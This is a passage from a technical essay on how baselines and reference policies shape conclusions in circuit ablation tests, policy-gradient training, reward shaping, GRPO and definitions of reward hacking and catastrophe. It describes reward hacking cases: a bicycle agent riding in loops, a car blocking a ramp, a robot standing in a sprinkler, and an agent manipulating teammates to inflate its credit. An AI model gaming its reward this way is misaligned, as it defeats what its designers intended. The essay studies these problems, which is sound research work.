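| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The rerun changed the numbers but still supported the conclusion that circuits made of single neurons are specific to their tasks, while circuits made of larger components hardly are. However, it changed the baseline only in the final test. EAP-IG, which adapts Integrated Gradients to the inside of a network, and RelP still found circuits by comparing each prompt with the same altered prompt as before. The search method also made a large difference. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLPs had only 23% of their combined components in common, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.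 Fast search methods can also have errors that no choice of baseline would fix. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces one such method's errors to its reliance on the slope at a single point, which can mislead when the rest of the network responds nonlinearly.

Other checks have had mixed results. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn "off-by-one addition" from examples, in which every sum is one too high. When these heads were ablated with zeros, means or a third method tailored to each prompt, the model stopped adding the extra one and gave the ordinary sum every time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when other heads fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four replacement values, and outperformed ablating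 one head at a time under all four, which scored between 0.603 (with zeros) and 0.753 (with means). *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looked for heads that models use in low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more with zeros than with means. It warns that a set of heads can score well under zero ablation partly because the ablation removes interference from other heads.

### Is the ablation part of the question?

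These results could mean that faithfulness scores are unreliable, since the same circuit can score 87% or well over 100% depending on the test. Researchers also use these scores to decide which components to include, so a different test might have led them to a different circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed components from GPT-2 small whenever ablating them did little damage. When they ablated components by replacing their activations with means, they could shrink the model by a third and it still predicted acronyms perfectly. When they used zeros instead, accuracy fell sharply once they had removed more than about a fifth of the model.

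Miller and colleagues prefer to treat the ablation as part of the task. On this view, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the machinery that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if they take that decision for granted and want only the machinery that picks the right name. The two answers for X-Proportion therefore do not conflict, because only one counts working out the positions as part of the task.

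This second reading is right where two ablations remove different information, as they do in X-Proportion and in the set-or-string task. It explains much less of the results for the indirect object circuit. Averaging over ABC prompts and resampling from them gave different scores, although both keep what those prompts share and the unrelated names give no reason to expect resampling to systematically favour the wrong answer. Scores also differed between averages over seven prompts and over a hundred, which are meant to answer the same question. These differences are better evidence that the measurement is unreliable.

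A circuit can also pass a clearly stated test and still misdescribe the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work of Gao and colleagues on small models trained on simple stories. Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, although a commenter on his post found the opposite in their own experiments. He then set a nonsense task, in which the model should put "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for an ordinary pronoun task.

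In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender works equally well. The full model was not relying on that shortcut, since it also chose correctly in 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, but many of the circuits relied on it and failed on those sentences.

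These results weaken the argument that unnatural states mostly hurt performance, at least when an algorithm chooses which nodes to ablate, because the algorithm can pick a set whose removal happens to push the output the right way. The results do not directly refute mean ablation, since Drori used zeros, and he suggests that means might have given more faithful circuits. Another commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so as to do the most damage. A circuit would then have to work across many baselines at once. The adversary would have to use one selection for a whole batch of prompts, because if it could adapt to each prompt, it might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit.

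## Baselines in reward shaping and credit assignment

The replacement value in a circuit test can change the conclusion about the circuit. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, researchers have proved that certain baselines don't change which policy is best or the average direction of training. The proofs all assume that the baseline stays the same whatever the agent does.

### Subtracting a baseline from the return

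Policy gradient methods let an agent try an action and then make that action more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, R for the return, and ∇ for the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The update is R ∇log π(a|s). With a baseline b(s), which may depend on the state, it becomes

(R − b(s)) ∇log π(a|s)

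The subtracted part averages to zero over the agent's possible actions:

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π, and because b(s), which is the same for every action, can move outside the sum. The second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

In a falling market, the assistant from the shares example sells with probability 0.2, which leaves the account at 95, and holds with probability 0.8, which leaves it at 80. If one parameter sets the probability of selling through a logistic curve, ∇log π is 0.8 after a sale and −0.2 after holding. A positive update to this parameter makes selling more likely.

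| Baseline | Update after selling | Update after holding | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | −16 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 12 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 92 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | −4 | 4 | 2.4 |

Against the baseline of 100, a sale looks like a loss, and a single sale makes selling less likely. The average update is still 2.4, because holding looks worse and happens more often. The baseline does change how much the updates vary. They range from −16 to 76 with a baseline of 0 but are all the same with a baseline of 92. A common choice of baseline is the policy's average return from the state, here 83. The return minus that average is called the advantage.

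If the baseline instead depends on the action, say 90 for selling and 70 for holding, the updates become 4 and −2. Their average is −0.8, so training makes selling rarer although selling is better. The proof fails because we can no longer move b outside the sum. In effect, the assistant now learns to maximize its margin over the baseline, which is 10 for holding but only 5 for selling.

Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* that adding back the slope of the average baseline corrects this. Here the correction is 0.2 × 0.8 × (90 − 70) = 3.2, which restores the average of 2.4. Several earlier papers had reported that corrected baselines of this kind greatly reduced noise without adding bias. Tucker and colleagues measured the noise on standard control tasks and found that learned action-dependent baselines did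 no better than ordinary ones. They then read the released code for three of the methods and found that it departed from the published formulas in ways that introduced bias. The reported gains depended on those departures.

### Rewarding progress toward a goal

An agent that gets a reward only at a distant goal may never reach it by chance, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress toward the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

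Suppose an agent is riding to a goal 10 metres away. It earns a reward of 100 for arriving and 1 for each metre it gains, and it loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 110. A lap from 10 metres away to 8 and back earns 2, so 56 laps earn more than riding straight there, and the agent can keep going. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The baseline for each step is the agent's previous position, so riding away from the goal makes the baseline easier to beat on the next approach. If the agent also lost 1 for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

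Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this repair. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. For a move from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

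[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain. In an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the discounted final potential shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the designer can set the potential of every final state to zero. Either way, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking cannot change. With a discount factor below 1, the cyclist gains 10 in total from shaping whether it rides straight to the goal or circles forever.

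*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy score best. If the designer leaves out γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent still discounts, the potentials no longer cancel in the sum, and the remainder rewards the agent for staying where the potential is high. If training stops each attempt after a fixed time, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) rewards the agent for being near the goal when time runs out.

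Shaping can still speed up learning. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several of these algorithms, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential Φ to the initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that the algorithm corrects with experience.

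### Crediting one agent in a team

When several agents share one reward, each agent's training needs a measure of what that agent contributed. A difference reward provides one:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G(z) is the team's reward when the agents take the actions z. The second term is the team's reward when a default action cᵢ replaces agent i's action and the other agents' actions stay the same. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a comparison with a team that lacks agent i.

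Suppose robot B is carrying boxes in a warehouse. Robot A can carry boxes too, wait, or block the aisle.

| A's action | Boxes moved | D if the default is waiting | D if the default is blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Block | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Each default subtracts a constant from every entry in the column, either 6 or 4, so A ranks its actions the same way under both. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, explaining that any action that raises D also raises the team's reward because the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent did. The default does affect whether A seems to have helped, since waiting contributes nothing when 6 is subtracted and two boxes when 4 is subtracted.

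The guarantee covers one agent's choice among its own actions, but not how to divide credit between agents. If two robots must work together to lift a crate worth 10, each has a difference reward of 10, for a total of 20. If either could have lifted it alone, each has a difference reward of zero.

The guarantee also needs the others' actions to stay fixed when A changes its own. Suppose A can announce that it will do all the carrying. B hears this and rests, and A moves 7 boxes alone. If A had waited while B still rested, the team would have moved 0 boxes, so A's difference reward is 7. If A carries alongside B, the team moves 10 boxes but A earns only 4. A therefore earns more by making the team depend on it, because its announcement lowers the subtracted term from 6 to 0. If the calculation instead lets B respond, as Billy might respond to the removal of Suzy's throw, B would have carried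 6 boxes without the announcement. The announcement then earns A 1 and carrying alongside B earns it 4, so the action that moves more boxes gets the higher reward.

Foerster and colleagues note that a default action can be hard to choose. Their method, COMA, replaces it with an average over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by its own policy:

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′ᵢ))

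Here u is the agents' joint action, Q is a neural network's estimate of the team's return, and the sum runs over agent i's possible actions u′ᵢ. If robot A carries with probability 0.5, waits with 0.3 and blocks with 0.2, its baseline is 7.6 boxes, and the three actions score 2.4, −1.6 and −3.6. The baseline does not depend on which action A took, so by the policy-gradient proof it does not change the average update.

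The same quantity would be useless as a reward to maximise, because the baseline rises whenever the policy improves, keeping the quantity's average over the agent's own policy at zero. COMA avoids this problem by using the quantity only to weight policy updates. COMA significantly outperformed comparable multi-agent methods in battles from the video game StarCraft.

### Comparing a language model's answers with one another

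Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, applies the policy-gradient baseline to language models. The model answers the same question several times, a checker marks each answer, and the group's average mark becomes the baseline. Other methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate that average. GRPO dispenses with it, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the model itself. Each answer's advantage is

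Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is its mark, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two answers in eight are right, μ is 0.25. Before the division, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

An answer's own mark enters the average, so strictly speaking the baseline depends on the action. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show why this is harmless. Let bᵢ be the average mark of the other answers, which does not depend on answer i. In a group of size G,

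Rᵢ − μ = [(G − 1)/G] × (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

Including an answer's own mark in a baseline averaged over eight answers only shrinks every update to 7/8 of its size, and a higher learning rate makes up for that. *Le Critique* (2026) reaches the same result and gives the more general condition that a baseline may use extra information without biasing the update if that information is independent of the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far.

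Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at groups with both right and wrong answers, since unanimous groups produce no update. On a question the model gets right 10% of the time, the average mark in mixed groups of eight is about 0.18, so the baseline is too high. They correct for this by reweighting questions by difficulty, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks. Their theorem concerns the estimated advantage, but it does not imply that the average update points in the wrong direction, because the unanimous groups would have added zero to that average anyway. The improvement may therefore come from giving hard questions more weight.

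Dividing by σ changes what the model learns. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticised GRPO for this division because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The paper also criticised GRPO for dividing by the length of the answer. This gives each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so the model drifts toward long wrong answers. The paper's modified version, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions. It stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and kept the model's reasoning performance.

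Bay and Yearick prove that when answers are marked right or wrong, GRPO's update for a question is σ, the standard deviation of the marks, times the difference between the average directions that favour its right and wrong answers. Without GRPO's division by σ, the update would be σ² times that difference. Because σ is largest when right and wrong answers are evenly split, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such methods, goes too far in describing GRPO as giving the most weight to nearly decided questions and the least to contested ones.

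| Right answers out of 8 | Multiplier with division (σ) | Multiplier without division (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The evenly split question has the larger weight with or without the division, but the division raises the harder question's weight from 44% to 66% of the evenly split question's. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) leaves out the division because it would emphasise groups whose average rests on a single success.

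Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can reverse the ranking of two policies. Training that only subtracts the mean maximises the average over questions of p, the chance of a right answer. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. Suppose one change to the model would raise p from 5% to 9% on a hard question, and another would raise it from 50% to 55% on a medium question. The second change adds more accuracy, 5 points against 4. But on the arcsine scale the first adds 0.16 and the second 0.10, so the first ranks higher under GRPO's objective.

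Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any such scale to plain accuracy, but they point out that, for a flexible enough model, the best policy under every scale is to answer everything correctly. The scale then affects only how the model reaches that policy during training, where GRPO may have an advantage when hard questions matter most. Bay and Yearick simulated 150 training steps on 6,000 questions, each with its own one-parameter model, and the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 99% with division and 88% without. Because these questions shared no parameters, improving one could not make another worse, whereas in a real language model it can.

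In a later experiment, *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) change the baseline itself. A model proposes four strategies for each problem and writes eight solutions with each. Each solution's baseline is then moved from the overall average either toward its own strategy's average or away from it. If the overall average is 0.4 and one strategy averages 0.75, shifting by 0.3 of the gap gives that strategy a baseline of about 0.51 or 0.30. Moving the baseline toward the strategy's average mostly rewards solutions that do well for their strategy, while moving it away gives extra credit to solutions from successful strategies.

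Both versions helped a little. Qwen3-8B-Base was tested on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem. It solved 65.6% of problems at least once with no shift, 66.4% with a shift toward the strategy's average, and 69.1% with a shift away from it. Plain GRPO without strategies reached 66.8%. With Olmo3-7B-Base, plain GRPO matched the better version at 72.9%, and on single attempts it beat both versions on all four competitions tested.

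The policy-gradient proof helps explain why opposite changes gave similar results. If we treat the strategy as part of the question, both baselines are nearly independent of the solution being scored. Apart from small effects of the solution's own mark, the two changes therefore produce the same average update and differ mainly in noise.

### Scoring each step by another model's chances

Grading only the final answer of a long solution does not show which steps helped. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They measure that chance by having a separate prover policy complete the solution from before the step and from after it. Training adds the difference, multiplied by a constant, to the usual credit for the final answer.

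One kind of prover makes K attempts and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the prover can recognise a right answer, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose the model's own chance of success is 30%, and that a good step would raise it to 40% and a bad step would lower it to 20%.

| Prover | Reward for the good step | Reward for the bad step |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | +0.10 | −0.10 |
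| Best of 4 | +0.11 | −0.17 |
| Best of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The strongest prover nearly always succeeds whichever step the model took, and a very weak prover nearly always fails, so neither distinguishes well between steps. The choice of prover can even change the sign of a step's reward. If a step sets up a method that only a strong model can finish, it might raise a strong prover's chance of success from 60% to 90% and lower a weak one's from 30% to 10%. The step then earns +0.3 with the strong prover and −0.2 with the weak one.

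The prover affects which steps training favours because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress and leave out the progress of later steps. Otherwise the result on shaping would apply, since the prover's chance of success is a potential and progress is a difference in potential. Over a whole solution, the progress rewards cancel, leaving the final mark minus the prover's chance at the start. In the last example, if the model goes on to the right answer, the later steps raise the weak prover's chance from 10% to 100%. Counting them would give the step −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, which is the final mark of 1 minus the prover's chance of 0.3 before the step. The prover would then be an ordinary state baseline, with no effect on the average update.

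Using the model as its own prover does not help either, because the progress term then only rescales the ordinary update, which already favours steps that raise the model's own chances of success.

Leaving out the subtraction causes a different failure. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's chance of success after the step, instead of by the change in that chance, the models learned only to rephrase the question. If the prover's chance is 95% both before and after such a step, the step's raw score is 0.95 and its progress score is zero.

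They recommend a prover that separates the model's good steps from its bad ones more sharply than the model itself does, without disagreeing too strongly about which are which. In their tests of Google's Gemma models on mathematics problems, a best-of-4 prover guided a search over solution steps better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it served as its own. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding only the final answer, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, was the best prover for training both itself and the 9-billion-parameter model.

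*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also uses a best-of-4 prover built from the model before training, but runs it directly instead of training a network to predict its success. If that model never solves a problem from any point it reaches, q is zero, four attempts are no better than one, and every step gets a progress reward of zero.

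## Reference values in definitions of reward hacking and catastrophe

The cyclist that rode in circles was clearly hacking its reward, but other cases are harder to classify. Nearly every trained agent falls somewhat short of what its designers wanted, so a usable definition of reward hacking needs a threshold, and someone has to choose the baseline that sets it.

### Hacking relative to a reference policy

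Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take the threshold from a reference policy, which they call the base policy. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the designers use in training. A policy trained on the proxy is hacking if two conditions hold:

- Over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, the proxy correlates positively with the true reward.
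- The trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The correlation condition rules out rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training an agent on the true reward with its sign flipped would go badly, but nobody would call the flipped reward a proxy. The condition is still fairly weak, because the two rewards may differ by any amount in states the reference policy never visits.

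Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated highway where AI-driven cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is a short commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under ordinary human driving, commutes are shorter when the average speed is higher. But when they trained on speed alone, an AI-driven car learned to stop on the on-ramp, which let highway traffic move quickly but left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely.

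Here is a simplified version, with invented numbers, in which one car on the ramp has three options.

| Action | Average speed (proxy) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitate | 20 | 2 |
| Merge | 50 | 6 |
| Block the ramp | 70 | 3 |

Training on speed produces a car that always blocks the ramp and earns a true reward of 3. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on which driver we compare the car with.

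| Reference policy | Correlation | Reference's true reward | Is always blocking a hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled: hesitates 49%, merges 49%, blocks 2% | 0.93 | 3.98 | Yes |
| Weak: hesitates 89%, merges 9%, blocks 2% | 0.84 | 2.38 | No |
| Aggressive: merges 50%, blocks 50% | −1 | 4.50 | No |

The weak driver earns less than 3, so the blocking car counts as an improvement. The aggressive driver earns more than 3, but speed and true reward move in opposite directions under that driver's habits, so speed is not a proxy and the definition does not apply. The reference policy therefore affects both conditions, and a better reference does not always make a policy more likely to count as hacking.

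### Staying close to the reference policy

Human drivers hardly ever block a ramp, so their behaviour gives little evidence about what speed is worth when someone does. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for departing from the reference policy's distribution of states and actions. They prove that, for any policy that does only things the reference sometimes does,

[J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R̃) − J(π₀, R̃)] / σ̃ − √[(1 − r²) χ²] }

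Here π is the trained policy, π₀ the reference, R the true reward, R̃ the proxy, and J a policy's average reward. The correlation r and the standard deviations σ and σ̃ of the true and proxy rewards all come from the reference policy's behaviour. The divergence χ² compares how the two policies spend their time:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) and μ₀(s, a) are the shares of time that the trained and reference policies spend taking action a in state s. It is zero when the shares match, and large when the trained policy often does something the reference rarely does.

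With the skilled driver as the reference, the ramp example gives these values.

| Policy | Average speed | χ² | Lower bound on change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always merge | 50 | 1.04 | +1.13 | +2.02 |
| Always block | 70 | 49 | −0.99 | −0.98 |

Merging has a higher lower bound than blocking, even though blocking gives higher speeds. Copying the reference gives a bound of zero, so a policy that maximises the bound cannot do worse than the reference. It may not do better, however, and Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. The guarantee is also weak when the reference is poor, since a car that matches the weak driver satisfies it while hesitating 89% of the time.

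Chatbot developers already use this kind of penalty when they train on a reward model learned from human preferences. They usually compare only action probabilities and use the KL divergence, which penalizes rare behaviour less severely than χ² does. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states and actions, but over many steps, comparing only actions can fail. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, so its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

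They tested the penalties in five environments, including traffic and insulin. The third was a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns. The fourth was a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a robot that waters tomatoes, where the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using χ² at the best penalty strength.

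| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Equivalent | Not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

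In every case, training without a penalty fell far below the reference, and penalising states and actions beat it. However, these results are for the best penalty strength, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know.

The reference policy for traffic imitated a standard model of human driving, the one for insulin imitated an existing controller, and the one for the pandemic imitated a mixture of invented and real government strategies. For the tomatoes, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward, then made it act at random 10% of the time to leave room for improvement. The score of 6.24 from penalising actions is an improvement on this weakened reference. It would count as hacking if the reference were instead the policy trained on the true reward, which scored 8.54, provided the proxy still correlated with the true reward under that policy.

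### Guarding against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the reference policy but change what the agent optimises. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference, and train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. For a policy that stays within what the reference sometimes does, the worst case has an exact formula:

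r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The result is the change in true reward, in standard deviations. The new term −P² makes the penalty smaller, because part of any departure from the reference is needed to earn more proxy reward. In the ramp example, the lower bound for always merging rises from 1.13 to 1.34. The bound for always blocking becomes −0.98, which equals the actual change.

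A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. A designer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy neglects.

Liu and colleagues report much better worst-case scores than the earlier method. In the traffic simulation with r set to 0.3, their policy's worst-case score was −268, compared with about −51,300 for the earlier method. It scored slightly lower on the true reward, at −750 against −689, though both beat the reference's −1,004. Their main comparison shows a similar pattern. The robust policy scored higher on true reward in the pandemic and insulin simulations and lower in the other three.

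A worst-case score of −268 is still far from a guarantee. Copying the reference would have scored zero, so training did not find the best policy by its own measure. The scores were negative at every value of r in all four environments for which Liu and colleagues publish a full range. The scores also exclude behaviour that the reference never showed, where the worst reward could be arbitrarily bad.

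The results depend heavily on r, which nobody can know without the true reward. Of the nine values of r tried in the traffic environment, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a robust policy that beat the reference policy. The earlier method beat the reference policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings, although those settings covered a narrow range of penalties. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, a criterion that does not require the true reward. Their method hedges against a wrong guess about the true reward, but it does not protect against a badly chosen reference policy.

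### Catastrophe and the value of having no agent

A single threshold also cannot show how bad a policy is. In the insulin simulation, scores of −74.8 thousand and −599 thousand both count as hacking because they fall below the reference's −72.6 thousand, even though the smaller gap is well within the variation between runs. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection to the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, and adds that because the analyst may choose any reference, a policy can fall below a very good reference and still do people some good.

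They look for two reference values to set a scale, and reject the usual candidates. Best-case value is what the best possible policy would achieve, but an agent can fall short of that and still be very useful. Worst-case value is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, whereas the usual worry about misaligned AI is that an agent pursues some other goal and does damage as a by-product, much as people who clear a rainforest harm its animals without setting out to torture them. The value of acting at random is a common zero point in reinforcement learning, but random actions could be nearly harmless in one environment and disastrous in another.

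Marklund and colleagues use these two values instead:

- The no-agent value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as they would have. Marklund and colleagues call it the baseline value. Research on side effects uses similar baselines, but mainly to penalise an agent's changes to the world.
- The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it is statistically independent of the true reward and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program.

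An agent that does worse than V∅ is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase does that too. The distance from V∅ down to V⊥ supplies the scale. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅

At η = 0, the world is no better than if the agent had not been deployed, and at η = 1, the agent has left it no better than an arbitrary world. The definition makes sense only if V∅ is higher than V⊥.

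They illustrate it with a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. One random square, S⁺, is the best place to be and another, S⁻, is the worst. The reward at square s is

exp(−d(S⁺, s)²/50) − exp(−d(S⁻, s)²/50)

where d is the number of steps between two squares. The world starts fairly close to S⁺, because people have already been improving it. If nobody deploys an agent, the world moves one step closer to S⁺ with probability 0.8 at each turn and otherwise stays put. The discount factor is 0.9.

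The orthogonal value is zero, because any square chosen without regard to S⁺ and S⁻ is as likely to be near one as the other. The no-agent value is about 7.8. The world would be worth about 4.1 if it stayed at its starting square forever, and the progress people would make adds the other 3.7.

Suppose an agent achieves 5, a case that Marklund and colleagues do not discuss but that can be worked out from their figures. Compared with the starting state held fixed, the agent has gained 0.9. Compared with the future without it, the agent has lost 2.8, which makes its performance 0.36-catastrophic. This verdict reversal comes entirely from whether the baseline includes progress that has not happened yet. An agent that froze the world at its starting square would score 4.1 and be 0.47-catastrophic, although it would have destroyed nothing that existed. That seems right if people would have made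 the progress, but "catastrophe" then covers lost improvements as well as destruction.

### The designer's beliefs and the choice of language

All of these values are averages over a prior, a probability distribution describing someone's beliefs about the starting state, how the world changes and the true reward. Marklund and colleagues use the designer's beliefs. The designer may be unsure of the facts and may not yet have worked out how to write down their own preferences, even if they could with enough time.

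Two designers who want the same things can therefore disagree about an agent. In the grid, suppose one designer expects people to keep improving the world, the other expects people to leave it alone, and both expect the agent to achieve 5. The first will think the agent harmful and the second will think it useful. Marklund and colleagues also accept that V∅ could fall below V⊥ if people were making the world worse, though they consider such cases contrived.

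They defend using the designer's prior rather than the agent's. The designer often builds in the agent's beliefs, so those beliefs are part of what we are trying to evaluate, and an agent with strange beliefs could pass a test based on them. They would also accept a third party's beliefs. This is a good reason not to let the agent set its own standard, but it does not settle which outsider's forecast to use.

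Averaging can also hide a rare disaster. If an agent in the grid has a 90% chance of achieving 9 and a 10% chance of achieving 0, its expected performance is 8.1. This is above the no-agent value, so the agent does not count as catastrophic for any η.

The orthogonal value also requires choosing a programming language, because the length of the shortest program depends on it. The choice makes no difference in the grid, where every course of events independent of the reward is worth zero on average. Marklund and colleagues argue that it makes little difference in realistic settings either, using the building game Minecraft as an example. A Python program of only about 12 symbols can describe a world where every block is random. Another short program describes a world of empty air. Neither world contains the city a player has spent months building, and a program describing a world with that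 city would almost certainly need to be longer. Both worlds probably also lack whatever the player most detests, so they are much better than the worst case.

Someone could design a language in which the player's ideal city has the shortest description, which would make the orthogonal value excellent. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect every commonly used language to lead to the same conclusion as Python. They prove that simple distributions cannot put much probability on complex states, but which states are complex also depends on the language. They leave open why states that are simple in ordinary languages should be so unlikely to be desirable.

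Their argument convincingly supports the broad claim that a random or empty world would be a catastrophe for the player. The exact value of η is less secure. Suppose the city is worth 100 without the agent, an empty world is worth 20 and a random one is worth 0. An agent that achieves 60 is then 0.5-catastrophic if the empty world has the shortest program, and 0.4-catastrophic if the random one does. Which world has the shortest program can differ between two ordinary languages, so with a threshold of 0.45, the choice of language would determine whether the agent counts as catastrophic.

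## Side-effect penalties and the meaning of doing nothing

The no-agent value only measures a policy from outside. A designer who wants to prevent side effects writes a baseline into the agent's reward, so a bad choice of baseline can give the agent a reason to do damage as well as lead to a wrong evaluation.

A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's task did not require. A robot that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward depends on the box and ignores the vase. Designers cannot list everything that a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore study a single general penalty, which turns the agent's reward into

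r(sₜ, aₜ) − β d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

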